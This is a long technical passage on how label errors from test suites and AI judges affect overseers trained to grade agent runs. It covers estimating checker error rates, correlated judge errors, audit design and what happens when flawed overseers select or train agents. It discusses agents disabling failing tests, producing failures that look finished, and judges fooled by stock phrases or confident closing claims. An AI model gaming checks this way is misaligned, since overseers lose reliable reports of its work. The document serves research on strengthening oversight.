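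This kind of error also does more damage to an overseer that is better at reading agent runs. An overseer that can't tell the finished-looking failures from the real successes gives all 500 runs the same score, 440/500 = 0.88. The correct score for the combined group is 0.80, so the label errors raise it by only 0.08. If the overseer can tell them apart, clean labels would teach it to score the failures at 0, but the checker's labels teach it to score them at 0.80.

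In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to let the error rates vary. They took three public datasets of rated chatbot responses, turned the ratings into two classes and flipped labels with a probability that depended on the response. They kept 5% of the labels clean and used them to estimate the error rates, which generally can't be determined from the noisy labels alone. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

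| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Backward correction, one rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Backward correction, separate rates for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate for all responses achieved about half of the possible gain on HelpSteer, two fifths on UltraFeedback and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. That rate also had to be the same for both kinds of error, so the comparison overstates the effect of variation between responses alone. Pan and colleagues generated the noise from another reward model's predictions, which guarantees that the errors are predictable from the text, whereas real labels presumably contain both predictable and unpredictable errors.

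### Which errors the record gives away

An overseer learns the label errors it can predict from the record and averages out the rest. Whether it learns a particular labelling fault can depend on how the developer collected the data.

Whether an overseer learns a human annotator's errors depends on what causes them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotator error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing lapses such as fatigue. It found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate. Lapses average out, but errors due to difficulty don't, because a confusing run misleads one annotator after another and the features that make it confusing are in the record. The effect of habits depends on who labels which runs. If a developer assigns runs at random, the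 overseer can't tell who labelled which run and learns the average of the annotators' habits. But if one lenient person labels all the database tasks, the overseer learns to be lenient about database tasks.

The false "good" labels that Xie and colleagues found among restart labels can be predictable too. If the continuing model nearly always repairs one type of mistake, steps with that mistake nearly always get a "good" label. An overseer meant to judge whether steps are sound then learns to approve them.

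Some overly strict tests that Zhang and colleagues describe require the exact wording of an error message in the original fix. On an unfamiliar task, an overseer can't predict the required wording, so it can learn at most that tasks of this type often end in failure. But every attempt at the same training task is graded by the same test, so within the training data the error is perfectly predictable from the request. An overseer can learn that any run beginning with the pylint complaint is probably a failure.

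More attempts at the same task don't cancel such an error, so it is better to collect a few attempts at each of many tasks than many attempts at a few tasks.

### Few examples and memorised labels

Even random errors can leave a pattern in a small dataset. Suppose only four runs in the data show an agent disabling a failing test, and all four actually failed. With a false-positive rate of 15%, there is a 48% chance that at least one is labelled a success. At least a quarter of the overseer's training examples of this behaviour would then be labelled successes. Rare behaviours are often the ones a developer most wants an overseer to catch, so it's worth having people check the labels on these runs individually.

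A large model can also memorise labels run by run, particularly if it trains on the same data several times. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked this while training a language model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. At first, the model's accuracy against the true answers rose equally on problems with right and wrong references. Later it kept rising on problems with right references but lagged on the others. Their explanation is that what the model learns from correctly labelled problems carries over to the others, as long as it starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference and the share of wrong references isn't too high. They trained a solver with reinforcement learning, so the timing may be different for an overseer.

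As a precaution, developers can stop training early, commonly by holding back some labelled runs and stopping when the overseer's agreement with their labels no longer improves. This catches memorised random errors, because they don't recur in the held-back runs. Systematic errors do recur, so learning them increases the overseer's agreement with the held-back labels.

In the running example, measuring accuracy against the checker's labels ranks a flawed overseer above a perfect one. With a cut-off of 0.5, an overseer that has learned to pass failed runs that look finished agrees with 360 + 80 + 490 = 930 of the checker's 1,000 labels, or 93%. A perfect overseer, which fails all 600 bad runs, agrees with 360 + 20 + 490 = 870, or 87%. Measured against the true outcomes, the flawed overseer is 90% accurate and the perfect one 100%.

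An overseer also can't reliably find the wrong labels in its own training set, because it reproduces the ones it has memorised instead of flagging them. An overseer trained on other runs avoids this problem, but it still repeats the systematic errors.

### Equally accurate labels, very different students

The clearest experiments on this question are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023). Researchers at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured the share of a performance gap that the larger model, or student, recovered. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its labeller, and 1 means that it did as well as the same model trained on true labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model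 typically recovered about half the gap. Students trained as reward models, the task closest to an overseer's, recovered much less.

An appendix varies the structure of the errors while holding their number fixed. In the simplest experiment, the student was a linear classifier that read a language model's internal representation of science questions. The labellers were linear classifiers that read only some of the same features, so the student could reproduce any of their mistakes exactly. Burns and colleagues compared three sets of labels:

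- With labels from such a classifier, the student did hardly better than its labeller. It agreed with the labels more often than the labels were right, so it had learned some of the mistakes.
- With true labels flipped at random until they were equally inaccurate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With a classifier's labels plus random flips, the student did about as well as the classifier whose labels had no flips.

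The third result matches the theory most closely. The student removed the random part of the error and kept the systematic part.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels, each with the same number of errors. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a well-trained model was most or least sure of the answer. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions very quickly. They often improved before picking up errors from a real weak model, and often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

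In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the weak model's opinion. The student could then copy the label without any understanding, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that favours the student's own confident predictions raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original questions but only to 0.046 on these.

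Agent runs can contain a similar cue when a judge's label repeats the agent's closing claim of success. An overseer can then predict the label from the closing message without examining the work. This is an inference from the experiment, but a developer could check it by removing or rewriting the closing messages and measuring how much the overseer's scores change.

### What later theory adds

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of the principle for a simplified student, one that fits a linear model to fixed features and has as much data as it needs. Split the labeller's squared error into C, the part the student is able to copy, and F, the part it filters out because its features can't express it. Let A be the error the student would have even with perfect labels. Then:

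labeller's error = C + F

student's error = A + C

The student beats its labeller exactly when F is greater than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of labels both have an average squared error of 5, but the student has an error of 3 after training on one and 6 after training on the other. These errors would result, for instance, if A were 2 in both cases and F were 4 in the first and 1 in the second.

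A developer who picks a label source by its accuracy can pick the wrong one. Li and Cai show that combining several labellers to minimise their joint error can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best combination. The error-minimising combination may nearly discard a labeller whose large errors the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which labeller is best for a given student, so some clean labels are necessary.

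The formula suggests that a more capable overseer isn't automatically safer, because it has a smaller A but may also be able to copy more of the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the strongest students in their main experiments instead copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes than smaller students did. They warn that this could change, since future models will probably be very good at imitating human judgments.

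A labeller can also go wrong because its training data differ from the data it labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies labellers that rely partly on a misleading cue, such as a pasture behind a cow. A minority of pictures break the link between cue and answer. If this minority is equally common in the labeller's training data and in the data it labels for the student, the student always beats the labeller given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat the labeller even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference. For an agent judge, the minority could be failures that look finished. If a developer tuned the judge on an old agent's runs and then used it to label a better agent's runs, where such failures are more common, the student might not beat the judge.

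Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time on only the examples where it is confident, which gave consistent gains on image benchmarks. This should work if the student is unsure about the mislabelled examples. In the running example, the student confidently scores failures that look finished at 0.80, so a second round might reinforce the error.

The number of labels also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) stresses that the student gains most from an intermediate number. It cites large experiments on language models in which adding more of a teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger. This fits the account above, because more labels average out random errors but also let the student copy the systematic ones more exactly.

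### When an overseer can surpass its labels

A student can thus outperform its labeller, and recent results are more encouraging than those of 2023. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether each of the weak model's answers is right. They then train a stronger model on only the answers that the network rates most likely to be right.

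In one test, a weak model that answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly supplied the labels for a student model with 13 billion parameters. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% after training on filtered labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. Across eight pairs of models, training on filtered labels gave significantly better results than training on true labels in one case and statistically indistinguishable results in five.

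The filter must be trained on questions with known answers, though they can come from a different dataset. It became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer could try it on a judge whose activations are available, but not on a test suite, which has no activations. The method also removes errors before training, so its results aren't evidence that a student avoids learning the errors that remain.

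Burns and colleagues are optimistic because the student may already be able to tell good work from bad, in which case the labels only have to elicit that ability. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether code follows the user's instructions. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly assumes in its theory that the strong model acquired knowledge relevant to the task during pretraining. If the true distinction is easier for the student to learn than the labeller's mistakes, the student can learn it before it learns the mistakes.

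An overseer trained on large amounts of code can probably recognise working code. It can probably also predict whether code will pass a typical test suite, and the labels match that prediction more closely. Where the two judgments differ, nothing in the training data favours the judgment about whether the code works. Pretraining may also offer little help in judging, for example, whether a user would have approved an action in an unfamiliar company's systems.

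None of these experiments involved training an overseer on agent runs. The closest is Jia and colleagues' test of their process reward model for mathematics. They replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct solutions in the training data with flawed ones, kept the "correct" labels, and found that the model remained robust. If the data began with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, replacing 20% means that one flawed solution in six has a "correct" label, a false-positive rate of 17%. As long as the added solutions resemble the flawed ones already in the data, these errors are close to random and, by the derivation above, should preserve the ranking. The test didn't cover the case where every solution with one particular flaw has a "correct" label.

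The missing experiment would start with agent runs whose outcomes have been carefully checked. Researchers would make two copies of the labels and add errors to both at the same false-positive and false-negative rates. In one copy, the false positives would fall on failed runs at random. In the other, they would fall mainly on failed runs that look finished. Researchers would then train an overseer on each copy and test both on clean labels to measure how much of the second pattern an agent overseer learns. Repeating this with a larger model would show whether it learns more or less of the pattern.

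## How to estimate the quality of the labels

To correct an overseer's scores, a developer needs the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates, which can't be determined from the labels alone. The developer can try to infer these rates from how often several cheap labellers agree, or pay for *trusted labels*, which are verdicts from people who have examined the work closely enough that the developer treats their verdicts as correct. Inferring the rates from agreement costs much less, but the estimates can be badly wrong when labellers make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

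### Error rates from agreement alone

The idea comes from medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Applied to agent runs, their method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

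1. Using the current error rates, compute the probability that each run succeeded.
2. Using those probabilities, recompute each labeller's error rates. A run with a 70% chance of success counts as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure.

Suppose three labellers are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, and successes and failures are equally common. The first labels a run "success" and the other two label it "failure". The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.045 if the run succeeded and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.060 if it failed. The run therefore has a 43% chance of having succeeded, so the two less accurate labellers narrowly outweigh the most accurate one.

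Alexander Ratner and colleagues applied this approach to labelling training data in 2016 and called it *data programming*. The labellers are mostly short programs that can each vote or abstain. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding interviews with the politician Bernie Sanders in television news. His name in the captions is good evidence of an interview, but its absence means little, so a program that searches for the name should abstain when it finds nothing. For agent runs, a program might vote "failure" if the user asks the agent to undo its work and abstain otherwise. A *label model* estimates how reliable each program is and turns the votes into a probability of success for each run. The overseer trains on these probabilities and can then judge runs on which every program would abstain.

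Fu and colleagues also show that three labellers are enough to solve for the accuracies directly. Each vote and the true outcome, Y, are coded as +1 for success and −1 for failure. A labeller's vote times Y is then +1 if the vote is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average of this product, a, is twice the labeller's accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 90% gives 0.8.

Nobody knows Y, but it drops out when two votes are multiplied, because Y × Y is always 1. If the labellers err independently, and equally often on successes and failures, the average product of two labellers' votes is the product of their values of a. Suppose the developer observes these averages:

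a₁ × a₂ = 0.48

a₁ × a₃ = 0.40

a₂ × a₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a₁ squared:

a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8

Therefore a₂ is 0.6 and a₃ is 0.5, and the developer has estimated the three labellers' accuracies as 90%, 80% and 75% without knowing the outcome of any run.

Real labellers usually have different false-positive and false-negative rates, and successes are rarely exactly half of the runs. Three labellers can still be enough to estimate these quantities. Their votes form eight possible patterns, which give seven independent frequencies, and there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of successes. The developer must also assume that most of the labellers do better than chance, because swapping "success" and "failure" throughout would fit the votes equally well. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven frequencies,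 so no data are left to check whether the labellers' errors are independent.

### When two labellers copy each other

Now suppose that labellers 2 and 3 share some of their errors, and that the average product of their votes rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Their true accuracies are unchanged, but the same calculation gives very different answers:

| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share errors |
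|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 85% |

The best labeller now looks like the worst, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy and so gives higher accuracy estimates to the two labellers that copy each other. The copying doesn't have to be extreme to cause this. Labellers 2 and 3 are both wrong on 12.5% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, which is a correlation of 0.43 between their errors.

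The effect on individual labels is larger still. A run that labeller 1 calls a success and the other two call a failure has a true chance of success of about 63%, given how often labellers 2 and 3 are wrong together. The label model, using the distorted accuracies, estimates that chance at 5%.

A fourth labeller can reveal shared errors but doesn't necessarily correct the estimates. Suppose it is right 85% of the time and errs independently of the others. The developer can now estimate each labeller's accuracy from three trios. The estimates for labeller 1 are 78%, 90% and 90%, and their disagreement shows that some errors are shared. Fu and colleagues combine such estimates by taking their mean or median. But two of labeller 2's three trios also contain labeller 3, so its estimates are 92%, 80% and 92%. The median is still 92%, and labeller 2 still ranks first.

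If every labeller makes the same kind of mistake, disagreement between them won't reveal it. Suppose four judges all base their votes on whether a run *looks* finished, and make independent errors in judging that. Their votes will fit the model perfectly, but the model will have measured how well they recognise runs that look finished rather than runs that are correct.

### How much language-model judges share

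*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading judges from seven model families are worth about two independent votes. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the most common answer from 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

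Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve this, since the two most similar judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dawid and Skene's method didn't solve it either. It was right on 70.7% of the pairs, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "shared errors" may be defensible answers that most people didn't choose. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

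Newer judges are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot responses. The judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the reference is wrong. If 3% of the references were wrong and three judges each erred independently on 5% of items, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the references barely changed the correlation, but they report this for a group of weaker judges, which err so often that a few wrong references affect the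 correlation much less.

Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But a majority vote of all eleven was right less often (91.5%) than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). The number of effective votes measures how much errors overlap, so a panel can have more effective votes than a smaller one and still be less accurate.

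The data from Shen and colleagues show the same problem on agent runs. Two related judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, marked the same step in 52 of 57 runs, while the most similar pair of distinct models, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, did so in only 21. But the related judges were mostly wrong about where runs were lost, since the agent's chance of success didn't drop at most of the steps they marked. A label model that treated these two judges as independent would still rate both very highly. Asking the same judge again is no better a test, since GPT-6 Astra gave identical answers in three passes on 19 of 20 runs.

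### Systems that weight weak verifiers

Despite these problems, several recent systems combine many unreliable verifiers with some success. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which uses up to 33 reward models and judges. Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, discards verifiers that seem uninformative, and finds the error rates that best explain how often each pair of verifiers agrees. It gets the overall success rate from trusted labels for 1% of the questions. The method assumes that the verifiers err independently.

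Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its choices were correct 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer. At least one of the 100 answers was correct on 91.9% of questions, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher than that. The researchers then used Weaver's combined scores as weak supervision to train an overseer with 400 million parameters, which kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

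*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no trusted labels. A standard method that assumes independent errors did worse than averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE therefore turns each verifier's score into a vote, choosing the cut-offs so that the votes come as close as possible to passing a test of independence that needs no labels, and then estimates the error rates from those votes. This beat averaging in all ten settings and roughly matched Weaver when the answers came from the larger of two models. (Lee and colleagues report 64.1% for Weaver on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, well below the 72.1% in the original paper, so Weaver's results may depend on details of the set-up.) Weighting can do little when none of the verifiers can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On 649 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE chose a correct answer 54.3%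 of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice.

A third system, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), is meant to model the errors that judges share. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and other influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. However, it is hard to tell which of the recovered influences is quality. By default, one version of CARE picks the influence that accounts for most of the shared variation. If a confident closing message sways most judges of agent runs, that version could pick the message's confidence instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality where the default may fail.

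Weaver and FUSE were developed on questions with short, known answers, which are easier to judge than an agent's run. For agents, it may help more to choose labellers that use different evidence than to add more models that read the same transcript. A test suite, a judge that sees only the changed code, and a record of what the user did next share fewer sources of error.

### What a hundred audited labels show

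Using trusted labels avoids the assumption of independence, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose an expert audits 100 randomly chosen success labels and finds 20 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong success labels is about 13% to 29%. Auditing 400 labels and finding the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 16% to 24%, because halving the width takes four times as many audits.

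To calculate the false-positive rate from this share, the developer also has to audit some failure labels. In the running example, 20% of the success labels and 7.3% of the failure labels are wrong, so 90 of the 600 true failures are labeled as successes, a false-positive rate of 15%.

With both error rates, a developer can recover the true success rate from the observed one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

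true success rate = (observed success rate − false-positive rate) / J

For the running example, this gives (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.40. It is the same correction that converts an overseer's score into a probability, applied to a whole set of runs.

Error rates are more useful than shares of wrong labels when the tasks change. On the harder tasks considered earlier, only 10% of runs succeed and the checker passes 22.5%. If its error rates are unchanged, the formula gives the true success rate, (0.225 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.10. If a developer instead assumed that 20% of success labels and 7.3% of failure labels were still wrong, they would estimate a success rate of 24%.

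The formula is reliable only if the error rates hold for the data it is applied to, and a low J magnifies any mistake. An error of 3 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 4 points in the estimate when J is 0.75, and 10 points when J is 0.3.

### Combining all the labels with a few audits

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids carrying error rates over from other data. The developer averages the cheap labels over all runs, then corrects the result by the average error found in a random audit of the same runs:

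estimate = average label on all runs + average of (true outcome − label) on audited runs

Suppose the developer audits 200 of the 1,000 episodes at random. About 90 have success labels, of which 18 are wrong, and 110 have failure labels, of which 8 are wrong. The correction is (8 − 18) / 200 = −0.05, so the estimate is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

The correction is right on average however bad the labels are, as long as the audited runs are a random sample. Good labels make it more precise. Here, the 200 audits combined with the checker's labels give about as narrow an interval as 380 audits would alone. With the best possible weighting of the labels, they would match about 440.

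Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a limit on such savings in 2024. As Kohli summarises the result, if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the need for trusted labels by more than half. The saving in the running example is slightly over half. The limit doesn't apply there because the checker is right 87% of the time and the agent only 40%.

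The limit matters more as agents improve. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the checker is also right 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between false positives and false negatives. Even with the best weighting, the checker's labels then reduce the number of audits needed by only about 20%, since always answering "success" would be just as accurate. The limit applies to measuring a model's performance, and a large number of cheap labels may still be useful for training an overseer.

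### Which runs to audit

Most of the runs audited in a purely random sample are ordinary. *Sampling by stratum* means dividing the runs into groups and deciding how many to audit from each. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 runs contain an irreversible action, such as deleting files. A random sample of 200 would include about eight of them, but a developer who samples by stratum can audit all 40. To calculate any overall estimate, the developer then has to weight each audited run in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

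A small preliminary check can show which groups need attention. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied short programming tasks that came with about three tests each. Before training a model on them, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward code that failed the larger set (rank correlation 0.80).

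The larger set of tests wasn't a trusted label either. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed it, using written rules that a person had adjudicated, and found that only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. A developer who treated the larger set as the truth would have counted about twice as many false positives as the review could confirm.

Zhang's study also shows how much less precise an audit is than its number of solutions suggests when errors repeat. If the 2,821 solutions were independent, the 95% interval around 47.6% would extend less than 2 points either way. But many were attempts at the same tasks, and when Zhang resampled whole tasks to account for this, the interval ran from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as it would be with 66 independent solutions. Audits, like training data, should therefore be spread over many tasks.

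### Confident learning

Some methods search for wrong labels automatically. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compares several, including *confident learning*, which trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of runs it hasn't seen. A label is suspect if the model predicts the opposite label with confidence above a threshold. Each label has its own threshold, which is the model's average confidence in that label across the runs that carry it. Counting the suspect labels also gives estimates of the two error rates.

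The method works well for errors that the model doesn't reproduce. In the example where the checker passes most failures that look finished, the overseer learns to score those failures at 0.80. Its average score on runs with a success label is 0.86, so the method flags a failure label only if the run scores 0.86 or higher. It flags a success label only if the overseer gives the run at least an 89% chance of failure.

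| Label | Kind of run | Runs | Overseer's score | Is the label wrong? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Real success | 360 | 0.90 | No | No |
| Success | Failure that looks finished | 80 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| Success | Other failure | 10 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Failure | Real success | 40 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Failure | Failure that looks finished | 20 | 0.80 | No | No |
| Failure | Other failure | 490 | 0.02 | No | No |

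Confident learning flags 50 labels, and all 50 are wrong, so an expert who reviewed only those would think the method works well. But it misses the other 80 errors and estimates the checker's false-positive rate at about 2% instead of 15%. Like many early methods, it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Goswami and colleagues note that newer methods let that chance depend on the example, often by assuming that similar examples should have the same label. That wouldn't help here, because the runs most similar to a failed run that looks finished may be other failed runs with the same wrong label.

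The labels that confident learning flags are worth checking, but checking them can't replace a random audit, because confident learning misses 80 wrong labels. A random sample of 200 runs would include about 16 of those.

### Testing with altered runs

A developer can also create runs with known labels. For example, they can remove a necessary edit from the final code of a confirmed success and submit the result to the checker, which should now reject it. Changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as rewriting the closing message, are just as informative.

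Such tests can expose faults that don't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave judges answers that contained only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A checker that catches all 50 planted faults could still miss up to about 6% of faults of that kind. Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because agents often test their own work and remove the obvious mistakes. The mathematics verifier mentioned earlier passed only 2% of wrong answers, but researchers had created those wrong answers by corrupting them. Its false-positive rate on a model's natural mistakes could be higher.

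### When experts disagree

Trusted labels contain errors too. In the study by Lù and colleagues, two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a web task had succeeded. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, each mislabeled about 6% of runs.

Errors of that size matter most when almost all of the checker's labels are correct. Suppose 7.3% of failure labels are wrong and an expert audits them with a 6% error rate. The expert will mark 12% as wrong, because they will reject more correct labels than they will miss wrong ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) also warns that even carefully made reference labels can contain errors, and advises keeping those labels strictly apart from any data used for training or for writing a judge's prompt.

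How to resolve a disagreement between experts depends on its cause. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one true label from tasks where annotators can have different but valid readings, and provide a statistical method for telling which description fits better. If one expert overlooked a failed command, checking the evidence again will settle the disagreement. If both lack information, such as what a deleted folder contained, someone has to ask the owner or inspect a backup, because more votes won't supply it.

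If experts interpret an ambiguous request differently, a majority vote would make the label look more certain than it is. The developer can instead record the share of experts who accept the run and train the overseer on that share. Reporting error rates as a range is also more honest. If 20 of 100 success labels are clearly wrong and experts can't resolve another 6, between 20% and 26% of the labels in the sample are wrong.

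### An audit plan for the 1,000 episodes

Suppose the 1,000 episodes consist of five attempts at each of 200 tasks, and the developer can pay for about 230 careful reviews and some second opinions. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Write down what counts as success before anyone looks at a run, including which side effects turn a solved task into a failure.
2. Pick one attempt at random from each task. Every episode then has the same one-in-five chance of selection, and no task appears twice.
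3. Add every remaining episode with an irreversible action. If there are 40 such episodes in total, about 32 will be left to add.
4. Give the experts the request, the full record and the finished work, but hide the checker's label and any judge's verdict.
5. Have a second expert review 50 of the episodes independently, and record unresolved cases separately.
6. Break 50 confirmed successes on purpose and run the checker on them again.
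7. Keep all audited episodes out of the overseer's training data, so that they can later test the overseer as well as the checker.

The random part of the audit should find about 18 wrong labels among 90 successes and 8 among 110 failures. These are the resulting estimates, ignoring any errors by the experts:

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among success labels | 20% | 13% to 29% |
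| Wrong among failure labels | 7% | 4% to 14% |
| J | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| True success rate | 40% | 35% to 45% |

This is precise enough to tell a useful checker from a useless one and to correct the overall success rate. Estimating separate error rates for many kinds of task would need more audits of each kind.

The audit may miss rare errors entirely. If a fault affects ten episodes, each from a different task, the random sample has an 11% chance of containing none of them. If the fault affects all five attempts at two tasks, the sample will include two of the ten, but the developer may not recognise them as examples of a pattern.

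The experts will also miss any harm that left no trace in the record or the finished work, such as a message that misled a colleague who never replied. A second expert helps little with this, because both read the same record. The audit also covers only outcomes, so step labels would need a separate check. An episode with a correct success label may still have many wrong step labels.

Estimates of a checker's error rates can also go out of date when the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Suppose a new agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, the same as the old one, but its failures are more convincing. The checker still passes 90% of successful runs, but its false-positive rate rises from 15% to 30%, so it passes 54% of the new agent's runs overall. A developer who corrects that figure with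 the old error rates will calculate a success rate of 52% and conclude that the new agent is much better than the old one.

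## What happens when a flawed overseer selects or trains agents

An overseer's errors do harm once a developer uses its verdicts to choose among an agent's runs, which is the simpler case, or to train the agent.

### The limit on selection

Suppose a developer reruns an agent until the overseer accepts a run. In the running example, the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and the overseer passes 90% of successes and 15% of failures. The probability that an accepted run is right is:

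(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 0.80

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts don't make an accepted run more likely to be correct. On a task that the agent solves only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives an accepted run a 0.045 / 0.1875 = 0.24 chance of being correct, so about three in four accepted runs are failures. Zhang credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with the finding that no amount of computation raises this limit.

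Acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. For 80% of accepted attempts on the hard task to be correct, it would have to multiply the odds by 76, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. Removing every false negative instead would only raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct from 24% to 26%.

Even the 80% figure assumes that the agent has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt. If it always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, rerunning until the overseer accepts gives a correct result only 40% of the time, because the overseer eventually passes a failed run on every unsolvable task. Limiting attempts helps in this case, since 80% of accepted runs are right with one attempt per task, compared with 58% with up to four.

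An overseer that outputs scores can do better by picking the highest-scoring run, but adding more attempts can then make its choice worse. Suppose the overseer ranks runs perfectly except for the 2% that fail in a way it scores above everything else. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, the chosen run is right 85% of the time with six attempts, 52% with 32 and 13% with 100, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of those failures. Shum and colleagues saw signs of this in software tasks, where reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew.

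### From choosing runs to training on them

Selection does not change the agent, but training does, and repeated training can raise the agent's success rate above the ceiling on selection as long as the overseer's errors are random. Suppose the agent is trained to imitate the accepted runs and learns to produce them in the same proportions. Its success rate rises from 40% to 80%. If the overseer then filters the new runs with the same error rates, a second round raises it to 96%. On the hard task, two rounds raise it from 5% to 24% and then to 65%.

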